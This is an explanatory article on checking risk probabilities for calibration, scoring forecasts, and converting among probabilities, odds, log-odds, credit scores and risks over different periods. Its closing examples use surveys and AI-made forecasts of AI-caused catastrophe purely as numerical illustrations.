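# Checking probability estimates of risk against what happened, and converting between risk scales

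## What does it mean for a probability of harm to be calibrated?

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined harm will occur within a defined period, such as a surgeon's statement that a patient has a 2% chance of dying within 30 days of an operation. The realised outcome is whether the harm occurred in that period. An estimate cannot be checked by seeing whether it matches its own outcome, because the estimate can take any value from 0 to 1 and the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Instead, checking calibration involves grouping cases that received about the same probability and comparing that probability with the proportion of cases in which the harm occurred. The estimates are calibrated if the two figures agree. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) gives the example of a forecast of about 0.80, where the event should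 have happened in about 80% of the cases that received that forecast.

Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters issue a probability every day and see the outcome the next. Even good forecasting systems can be miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, from the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 model runs. The share of runs with rain serves as the probability. Rain fell on 12.5% of days when that share was between 17% and 38%, and on 48% of days when it was between 40% and 81%. The system therefore overstated the chance of rain over most of both ranges.

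### What a single outcome can show

Suppose the surgeon estimates a 10% risk of death and the patient dies. If the estimate was right, one in ten such patients would be expected to die, so this death does not show that it was wrong. Nor would the patient's survival have shown that it was right. The death is still some evidence, because it was nine times as probable under a colleague's estimate of 90%, and so it favours the colleague's estimate.

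A single case can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, because only those rule an outcome out. A forecast of 0.1% looks very bad when the event happens, but the forecaster can still say that this was the one time in a thousand. That defence becomes less plausible as such cases accumulate. If ten unrelated patients are each given a 10% risk of death and all ten die, the estimates imply that this had a probability of one in ten billion. Almost anyone would reject the estimates rather than believe in such a coincidence, although the deaths don't prove the estimates wrong.

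### The base rate, and why calibration is not enough

The base rate is the overall frequency of an event in a group. If it rains on 30% of days, the base rate of rain is 30%, and a forecaster who says "30%" every morning without looking at the sky is calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast. Dawid mentions this forecaster in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) to show that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. A surgeon who knows that 2% of all patients die is equally well calibrated by telling every patient "2%", whether the patient is thirty with a hernia or eighty-five with a ruptured artery.

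These forecasts lack discrimination, the ability to separate cases in which the event happens from cases in which it does not. Suppose that in the same town it rains on 60% of the days that follow a wet day and about 17% of the days that follow a dry one, which averages out to 30% of all days. A second forecaster who says 60% after wet days and 17% after dry ones is also calibrated, and her forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

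A model that discriminates well can still lead to wrong treatment decisions if it is poorly calibrated. Medical statisticians usually measure discrimination by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient who does not. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered to everyone with an estimated risk above 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110.

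### Scores that reward honesty

A single score can reflect both qualities, provided that it does not tempt forecasters to say something they don't believe. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. His remedy, now the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

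$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability stated for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Brier's own version also adds the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every score. Without that addition, his ten sample forecasts scored 0.095. Three of the ten days were wet, so a forecast of 30% every day would have scored 0.21.

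Now take a forecaster who believes that the probability is $q$ and states $p$. Her expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on her forecast, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when $p=q$, so she does best by stating her belief. If the penalty were instead the distance between forecast and outcome, her expected penalty would be $q+p(1-2q)$, and anyone who thought an event less likely than not would do best to say 0%.

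The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it does not, so lower is again better. Its expected value, and the slope of that value as $p$ changes, are

$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),\qquad L'(p)=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it, which again puts the minimum at $p=q$. A score that only the true belief minimises is called strictly proper (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, for independent events, adding up the logarithmic scores amounts to multiplying together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to everything that happened.

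Both scores reward honesty, but they differ enormously in how they treat a small probability that turns out badly.

| Probability stated | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

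When the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% does worse than a forecast of 1% by 0.018 on the Brier score and by 2.30 on the logarithmic score. The Brier score barely changes between forecasts of "one in a hundred" and "one in a thousand", or even between "one in a thousand" and "impossible".

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared the Brier and logarithmic scores at a true probability of 0.1%. They chose that value because it was comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. The Brier score is symmetric around the true probability, so a forecast of zero gets a better average score than any forecast above 0.2%. Under the logarithmic score, zero never gets a better average score than a forecast between 0% and 100%, as long as the event is possible.

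*The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding from similar examples that nobody should use the Brier score to evaluate forecasts because it encourages very small or zero probabilities. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% cannot improve her expected Brier score by saying 0%, but she loses very little by doing so. If the true probability is 1%, saying 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by under 1% and the expected logarithmic score by about 25%. With few cases, luck easily hides the smaller loss. The logarithmic score has the opposite weakness, because a single forecast of zero for an event that happens makes the whole average infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever runs a comparison has to decide which errors matter most, preferably before seeing the results.

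A good Brier score does not show that forecasts are calibrated. Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that even a forecaster who knows every risk exactly has an expected score of $q(1-q)$ for an event with probability $q$. This is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for a 10% risk. For a one-in-a-thousand harm it is about 0.001, and a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero scores about the same. In one of Hoessly's simulated populations, a model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064, which is better than the median of 0.167 for a model with perfect knowledge in another population, where the risks ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Comparing Brier scores therefore makes sense only for forecasts of the same cases. Statisticians can also split the score into parts that measure calibration and discrimination.

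### Four levels of calibration

Whether a set of estimates counts as calibrated depends partly on how finely one sorts the cases. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last.

Mean calibration, or calibration on average, requires only that the average estimate equal the overall event rate. If a surgeon's estimates of the risk of death average 2% and 2% of the patients die, the estimates are calibrated on average, even if most of the deaths were among the patients with the lowest estimates.

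Weak calibration adds a condition on the spread of the estimates. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the estimates, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The coefficient, called the calibration slope, should be 1. The intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. A slope below 1 means that the estimates are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting the results of surgery, gives the example of a model that predicts almost certain harm for a group in which 75% of patients suffer it, and almost no chance of harm for a group in which 25% do. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are too close to the average.

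Moderate calibration, the ordinary definition from the start of this section, means that among patients with an estimate of 25%, one in four has the event. Weak calibration does not guarantee this, because two numbers, the slope and intercept, cannot describe every shape of error. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues fitted a model to 10,000 patients but left out a strong interaction between two predictors. On those same patients, the slope and intercept were perfect, as this fitting method ensures, but the estimates did not match the observed frequencies.

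Strong calibration requires the estimated risk to match the observed frequency for every combination of patient characteristics in the model. A patient would want this, since a group with an estimate of 10% may include some people whose risk is 2% and others whose risk is 30%. But it is almost impossible to check. Four characteristics with three values each make 81 combinations, and in a simulation with 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed frequency could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients, the observed frequencies still differed from the estimated risks even though the model had the correct form, and they matched only when there were ten million patients.

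Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for moderate calibration. They prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are, on average, no worse than treating everyone or treating no one, provided that false alarms and correct alarms are weighted to match the treatment threshold. This guarantee is modest, since it also applies to the surgeon who says "2%" to everybody, because all the patients form one group and 2% of that group die.

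### Forecasts made one after another

Dawid compares forecasts only with what happened, without grouping similar patients or assuming a "true" probability behind the forecasts. Dawid doubts that a true probability of rain tomorrow has practical meaning, whereas Hoessly's algebra assumes that each patient has an individual risk that nobody can observe.

In Dawid's theorem, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for each day on the day before, knowing everything that has happened so far. A checker selects days to test by any rule that uses only what was known the day before. Without this restriction, the checker could select only dry days, and the proportion with rain would be zero whatever the forecasts were. After $k$ days, let $p_k$ be the proportion of the selected days on which it rained and $\pi_k$ the average forecast for them. Dawid proves that if the number of selected days grows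 without limit, then $p_k-\pi_k$ tends to 0 with probability one, according to the forecaster's own probabilities. The days need not be independent or alike. Under the forecaster's probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand, so the average error approaches zero over a long run.

This test is much harder to pass than ordinary calibration because the tester can choose which days to check. The forecaster who always says 30% passes the ordinary check, which uses the days with a forecast near 30%. But he fails if the tester chooses the days that follow rain, because in the town described above it rains on 60% of those days.

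The theorem implies that any coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. If the temperature exceeded his median forecast on 80% of days for years, he would have to attribute it to chance. Dawid found this unacceptable. He thought a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, and revise them if they fail a test chosen in advance, even though the revision is incoherent and may not improve the forecasts. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, accepted the theorem but asked what finite record should persuade anyone of miscalibration, since no finite record settles what happens in the limit. Dawid's advance test is a workable answer, but it is a significance test and can therefore give the wrong result.

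Dawid doubted that any coherent method could correct itself well enough to stay calibrated whatever happened, but he left the question open. Oakes (1985) showed that none can, using an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the probability of rain is 80% whenever the forecaster says less than 50%, and 20% whenever he says 50% or more, then every number he can state is wrong. Unlike the weather, people sometimes do react to forecasts. For example, a surgical team that hears "30% risk of death" may postpone the operation, and the patient may live partly because of the estimate.

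## How do probabilities, odds, log-odds and scores convert into one another?

A surgeon who puts a patient's risk of death at 2% could also give it as odds of 1 to 49 or log-odds of −3.89. A lender might write a 2% risk of default as a credit score of 599. Anyone who knows the formulas can convert any of these figures into any other.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

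$$o=\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=\frac{o}{1+o}.$$

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no limit in either direction:

$$\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

Alan Turing used a different unit, the deciban, in his codebreaking during the Second World War. A ban is a factor of ten in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban, by analogy with the decibel:

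$$d=10\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/10}}.$$

One unit of natural log-odds is 4.34 decibans. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, traces the unit's name to Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for the work.

Credit scores run the other way, because a higher score means a lower risk. They use the odds against default, $(1-p)/p$. The designer of a score chooses a base score, the odds it stands for, and the number of points that doubles those odds. The documentation for Datrics' *Scorecard*, a piece of credit-scoring software, gives the example of 600 points for odds of 50 to 1, with 20 points to double the odds. This leads to

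$$S=A+B\ln\frac{1-p}{p},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(S-A)/B}},$$

where the factor is $B=20/\ln 2\approx 28.85$ and the offset is $A=600-B\ln 50\approx 487.12$. A score of 640 is two doublings above 600, so it means odds of 200 to 1, or a 0.50% risk of default.

| Probability of harm | Odds | Log-odds | Decibans | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 | −30.0 | 686 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | −20.0 | 620 |
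| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | −16.9 | 599 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | −9.5 | 551 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 487 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 9.5 | 424 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 20.0 | 355 |

The risk that a score represents depends on the scale its designer chose. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, set 650 points to mean about 4.7 good loans for every bad one, with every 30 additional points doubling those odds. On their scale, 650 points is a 17.5% risk of a bad loan, while on the scale in the table it is a 0.35% risk. Lenders therefore rely on "odds charts", which list the odds for each range of scores. One from the credit bureau Experian, for the credit score VantageScore 3, lists 272.5 good outcomes per bad one at 789 to 799 points and 932.3 at 823 to 850 points, or risks of 0.37% and 0.11%.

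### Why evidence adds up in log-odds

Bayes' rule tells us how much a piece of evidence $E$ should change the odds of a hypothesis $H$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

Turing called the last fraction the factor in favour of the hypothesis, and statisticians now call it the Bayes factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The philosopher Charles Peirce had named this amount the weight of evidence in 1878, though Turing, according to Good, did not know this.

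Suppose a blood test is positive in 80% of patients who go on to have a complication and in 8% of those who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds of a complication by ten, which adds 10 decibans. If a patient's risk was 1%, the result moves her from about −20 to −10 decibans, which is a risk of 9.2%. A second positive test of the same strength raises her risk to about 50%, but only if it provides new information. If both tests measured the same protein, the second would probably add much less than 10 decibans.

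The same 10 decibans take a patient who started at 50% to 91%. Equal amounts of evidence move a probability by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on where it starts. Going from 1% to 2% slightly more than doubles the odds and adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04 and so takes hardly any evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* makes the same point about the ends of the probability scale, where vast differences look small. For example, going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten.

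I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive, and he expected the unit to improve the judgement of doctors and lawyers. He cites no experiment for this. An increase of one deciban raises a probability from 50% to 55.7%, or from 1% to 1.26%.

Turing also found that if the weight of evidence for the true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. A test that yields 10 decibans on average has a standard deviation of about 9, so its result favours the wrong hypothesis roughly one time in seven.

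Going from 1% to 2% still adds as much expected harm as going from 50% to 51%. If a complication costs a hospital £100,000, each step raises the expected cost by £1,000. Calculating an expected cost requires converting log-odds back to probabilities, as does finding the chance that at least one of two harms occurs. *log odds are better than probabilities* concedes that the probabilities of three rival outcomes add up to 1, while their log-odds follow no such simple rule.

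### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Medical studies often compare two groups by their odds ratio, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. The risk ratio divides the probabilities instead. Odds ratios are common because logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, treats the log-odds as a sum of terms, one for each patient characteristic. If the term for smoking is 0.69, smoking multiplies the odds by $e^{0.69}$, or about 2.

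Many readers take an odds ratio of 2 to mean "twice as likely". A 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, and doubling these gives 2 to 4, which is a risk of 33% and not 40%. A 0.1% risk does almost exactly double, to 0.1998%. If the comparison group has a risk of $r$, the two ratios convert as follows:

$$RR=\frac{OR}{1-r+r\,OR},\qquad OR=\frac{RR\,(1-r)}{1-r\,RR}.$$

Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, say that the odds ratio can be read as a risk ratio when the outcome is uncommon, for example below 10%. This works well enough for small effects. At a baseline risk of 10%, an odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.82, but an odds ratio of 5 corresponds to only 3.57.

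The best-known misreading of an odds ratio followed *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (1999). Doctors watched videotapes of actors portraying chest pain and decided whether to refer them for a heart test. The odds ratio for referral was 0.60 both for Black patients compared with white patients and for women compared with men. Newspapers and television reported that Black patients and women were "40% less likely" to be referred. According to Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care*, the doctors referred Black patients only 7% less often than white patients. They referred 90.6% of white men, white women and Black men, and 78.8% of Black women. Referral was so common that modest differences in probability became large differences in odds. For Black women compared with the other three groups, the odds ratio is 0.39 and the risk ratio is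 0.87. The journal's editors later took responsibility and wrote that they should not have allowed odds ratios in the abstract.

People still mistake odds ratios for risk ratios. Voas and Watt, in *The odds are it's wrong*, count this among three common ways people misunderstand logistic regression. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes a trial of drug labels in which 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one kind of label and 3 of 14 with the other. The published odds ratio was 13.4, but the risk ratio was 3.7.

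Odds ratios have some advantages over risk ratios. A risk ratio of 2 can't be applied to a risk of 60%, because the result would be 120%, but an odds ratio of 2 raises that risk to 75%. The odds ratio also gives equivalent results for an event and its absence. Gallis and Turner discuss a trial in which 64% of patients in one group took antibiotics and 78% in the other. The odds ratio is 0.50 for taking antibiotics and 2.0 for not taking them, and these are reciprocals. The risk ratios are 0.82 and 1.64, so the effect looks much larger when the outcome is not taking antibiotics. Studies that recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people cannot measure risk, so the odds ratio may be the only valid choice for them.

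Converting between a risk ratio and an odds ratio requires the risk in the comparison group, which researchers sometimes have to guess. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on heat thresholds for maternal health* assumed a risk of 7.5% for every study whose result it converted to an odds ratio. At that risk, a risk ratio of 2 becomes an odds ratio of 2.18. If the true risk were 20%, the same risk ratio would become an odds ratio of 2.67.

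The formula can also give the wrong risk ratio when a study has adjusted its odds ratio for other characteristics. Suppose half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, and a treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 4. The risks become 31% and 80%, so the average rises from 30% to 55.4%, a risk ratio of 1.85. Putting the average risk of 30% into the formula gives 2.11. Gallis and Turner therefore advise against the formula and recommend a regression that estimates the risk ratio directly. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, prefer to report the two probabilities where that is convenient, which avoids the problem.

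### Averaging several people's estimates

Suppose that one engineer puts the risk of a dam failing at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%. The average of the two probabilities is 5.05%. Averaging the log-odds and converting back is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{999}\times\tfrac{1}{9}}\approx 0.01055,\qquad p\approx 1.04\%.$$

The two answers differ almost fivefold, although both rules give the engineers equal weight.

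The case for averaging probabilities is clearest when one estimate is right and nobody knows which. Suppose a hospital gives each patient one of two anaesthetics at random, and one kills 0.1% of patients while the other kills 10%. Among 2,000 patients, about 1 of the thousand given the first and 100 of the thousand given the second would die, or 5.05% overall. Averaging the log-odds would give an estimate of 1.04%, which is badly miscalibrated. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and cannot tell which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%.

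People who prefer log-odds argue that a group should respond to evidence as a single rational person would. Suppose an inspector finds a crack that is ten times as likely if the dam is going to fail as if it isn't. If each engineer updates first, their estimates become 1% and 53%, which average 26.8%. If they average first and then update, their 5.05% average becomes 34.7%. Averaging log-odds gives 9.5% in either order, because the crack adds the same amount to both engineers' log-odds and so to the average.

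This argument is weaker than it looks. In the hospital, 34.7% would be the correct answer after a warning sign of that strength. The sign is more common among patients who received the dangerous drug, so seeing it should also raise our probability that the patient received that drug. 26.8% is wrong only because it still gives the two drugs equal weight. The argument is stronger if neither engineer's estimate is the single correct one and each has formed an opinion from part of the evidence.

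The rules also differ in how strongly they respond to very low estimates. If the first engineer lowers her estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the average of the probabilities barely moves, from 5.05% to 5.00%, but the average of the log-odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.03%. Neither change depends on how good her reasons are. If she says zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever her colleague says.

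Averaging log-odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose that one forecast gives three candidates in an election 98%, 1% and 1%, and another gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. Averaging the log-odds for each candidate gives 41.3%, 1% and 41.3%, which leaves 16.4% unaccounted for. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each candidate and rescale the results to add up to 100%. But the second candidate then gets 4.8%, even though both forecasts gave 1%. Averaging the probabilities keeps that candidate at 1% and gives the other two 49.5% each.

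For estimates of serious harm, it seems best to average probabilities when forecasters hold rival theories of how the harm could happen, since one theory may be right. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when they broadly agree on how things work but have seen different evidence. Some analysts then move the pooled estimate further from 50%, which is called extremising. Either way, readers also need the separate estimates, because a pooled estimate of 5.05% could come from two forecasters who agree or from two whose estimates differ a hundredfold.

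### Correcting for a different base rate

A model's estimates depend on how common the event was in the data used to train it. King and Zeng assembled 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries since the Second World War, of which 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. They point out that researchers could save up to 99% of the cost of collecting new data by studying all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs. But a model trained on equal numbers of warring and peaceful pairs would greatly overestimate the risk of war.

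Bayes' rule provides the correction. Let $b$ be the base rate in the training data, $b'$ the true base rate, and $x$ everything the model knows about a case. In the training data, the model's estimate $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{event})}{P(x\mid\text{no event})}.$$

The correct estimate $p'$ satisfies the same equation with $b'$ in place of $b$. If the last fraction is the same in both settings, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

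$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

A model trained on data in which half the cases were positive might give a new case a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the true base rate is 1%, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8.3%. Counting cases gives the same answer. At that base rate, 10,000 cases include 100 events. A warning sign found in 45% of events and 5% of non-events appears in 45 events and 495 non-events, so 8.3% of the 540 cases with the sign are events.

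The correction here subtracts 4.60 from the log-odds of every estimate. King and Zeng therefore change only the constant term of a logistic regression. The order of the cases and the AUC stay the same. For a model trained on equal numbers of warring and peaceful pairs, an output of 90% would become about 3%.

The correction assumes that cases with the event look the same in the training data as in the real world, and that the same is true of cases without it. It works if flu becomes more common in winter but its symptoms don't change, and fails if a new strain with milder symptoms arrives. Careless selection of cases can also violate the assumption. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have liver cancer. The two groups differ in more than cancer, because the patients also sought medical care and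 found the right specialist.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate an unknown base rate from new cases whose outcomes are also unknown. Their method starts with the training base rate, corrects the model's outputs, averages the corrected outputs to get a new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true rate was 20%, the method estimated 21.4% on average, and when it was 10%, it estimated 14.7%. At a base rate of 10%, an output of 90% should become 50%, but using 14.7% makes it 61%. The lowest rate they tried in this experiment was 10%, so the results provide little evidence about harms that happen once in a thousand cases.

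King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when the data contain few of them. Correcting the base rate does not remove this error either. By their rough approximation, a simple model fitted to 1,000 cases with 10 events would estimate the odds about 5% too low.

### Scores that nobody has fitted to outcomes

Every formula above needs a starting figure that is a probability or has a known relation to one. An expert who rates a danger at 7 out of 10 can put 0.7 into the log-odds formula and get 0.85, but she still doesn't know how often the dangers she rates at 7 cause harm.

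A computer model's output may not be a probability even if it lies between 0 and 1. The loan model of Sinay and colleagues gave higher outputs to safer loans. They compared its outputs with what happened to about 20,000 loans that were not used in training. On the curve they fitted, an output of 0.5 corresponded to eight good loans for every bad one, a risk of 11%. Someone who read that output as a probability would have estimated the risk at 50%. Converting the output to points would have hidden the mistake, because the points formula accepts any number.

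The result also depends on how well the curve fits. Sinay and colleagues wanted 650 points to mean odds of 4.7 to 1. The observed odds at about 650 points were 6.6 to 1 when they converted the outputs with a straight line, and 4.3 to 1 with a cubic curve.

Models trained on yes-or-no outcomes are a partial exception. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation*, show that if training minimises any reasonable measure of error, a computable formula turns the model's output into a probability. The formula exists because the model was trained on outcomes. An expert's rating out of 10 doesn't come from such training, so we can only learn what a 7 means from what happened after earlier 7s.

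## How can risks stated for different periods, events or in words be compared?

A 2% risk of dying within 30 days of an operation is much more alarming than a 2% risk of dying within ten years. A patient who hears only that death is "unlikely" may not know which number the surgeon has in mind. A formula can convert a risk from one period to another if its assumptions about the risk hold. Differences in the event or in what people mean by a word are harder to deal with.

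### From years to decades

Suppose that a dam which is still standing has a probability $p$ of failing in the coming year, and that $p$ never changes. The dam survives one year with probability $1-p$, two years with probability $(1-p)^2$ and $T$ years with probability $(1-p)^T$. The probability that it fails at some point in those $T$ years is therefore

$$P=1-(1-p)^T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-(1-P)^{1/T}.$$

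A dam with a 1% risk of failing each year has a 9.6% risk of failing within ten years and a 63% risk within a hundred. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years would give 10% and 100%, but 100% would mean that every such dam fails within a century.

Statisticians often prefer the hazard rate, which is the risk per unit of time given that the event has not yet happened. To derive it, cut each year into $n$ short intervals, each with a risk of $h/n$. The dam survives $T$ years with probability $(1-h/n)^{nT}$, which approaches $e^{-hT}$ as the intervals get shorter. This gives

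$$P=1-e^{-hT},\qquad h=-\frac{\ln(1-P)}{T}.$$

A 10% risk over a decade is equivalent to a hazard of 1.05% a year and a yearly probability that is also 1.05%. The two measures differ more when the risk is large. A 90% risk over a decade is equivalent to a hazard of 23% a year and a yearly probability of 20.6%, while dividing 90% by ten would give only 9%. Hazards are convenient because they can be added, both over successive periods and across independent causes.

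The 1.05% applies to each year of the decade only if the hazard is constant. A 10% risk over a decade could also mean no risk for nine years and a 10% risk in the tenth. The formula would then still give the correct average hazard, but the wrong risk for every year. Extending a 2% risk of death within 30 days of surgery to a full year at a constant hazard gives 22%, which is far too high for most operations because the danger is concentrated in the first days and weeks.

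Uncertainty about a yearly risk also affects the risk over longer periods. If engineers think a dam is equally likely to be sound, with no risk of failure, or defective, with a risk of 2% a year, the risk in the first year is 1%. A defective dam has an 87% chance of failing within a century, so the overall risk for the century is half that, about 43%. A steady risk of 1% a year would give 63%. The risk is lower because each year the dam survives makes it more likely to be sound, so the estimated yearly risk falls even though the dam hasn't changed.

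A probability stated without a period cannot be converted to an annual hazard. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers in December 2024 how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%. The question, as Portfolio quotes it, has no time limit. An answer of 10% means a hazard of about 0.5% a year if the respondents had the next 20 years in mind, but about 0.05% a year if they had the next 200 in mind.

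### From one task to a million

The same algebra works when the risk comes with each use of something instead of each year. If a piece of software fails disastrously in one task out of a million, and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a million tasks is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

If each task independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a million tasks will produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. After three million tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 95%.

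Tasks are often not independent. Suppose that the million tasks are 1,000 different requests, each sent by 1,000 users, and that the software always handles the same request the same way. There are only 1,000 separate chances to fail, so the probability of any failure is about 0.1%. But each failure affects 1,000 users, so the average number of failures is still one. Someone who judged this software by whether it had ever failed would think it much safer than the software with independent failures, although both cause the same expected harm.

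However the failures are related, the chance of at least one lies between the chance for a single task and the sum of the chances over all tasks. In this example those limits are one in a million and 100%, so the failure rate per task is little use for estimating the chance of at least one failure unless one also knows how the failures cluster. The rate may not apply at all if somebody is searching for a request that makes the software fail, since they can repeat that request once they find it.

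### A forecast with a changing hazard

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. At launch it used four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard shows the median of the four models' probabilities.

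One of the questions asks about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. On 10 September 2026, the median forecasts were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. To find the hazard within a period, subtract the logarithms at its two ends and divide by its length. For 2031 to 2050, this is

$$h=\frac{\ln(1-0.0047)-\ln(1-0.06)}{20}\approx\frac{0.0572}{20}\approx 0.29\%\text{ a year}.$$

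| Period | Probability by the end of the period | Average hazard during the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% a year |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% a year |

Spreading the 12.3% evenly over the 74 years to 2100 gives 0.18% a year, about 18 times the 0.01% forecast for the first year. Because 0.01% is rounded, the original forecast could be anywhere between 0.005% and 0.015%, which puts the factor between 12 and 35. Human forecasters produced a similar pattern in a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022. As Hadshar describes, experienced forecasters with strong records gave a comparable event a probability of 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. Spreading the second figure evenly would overstate the risk before 2030 more than twenty times.

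The drop in the hazard after 2050 may reflect an assumption in the models' estimates that the world will become better at controlling AI. It could also come from the kind of uncertainty that applied to the dam, because if AI has not caused a catastrophe by 2050, that is some evidence that it was never very dangerous.

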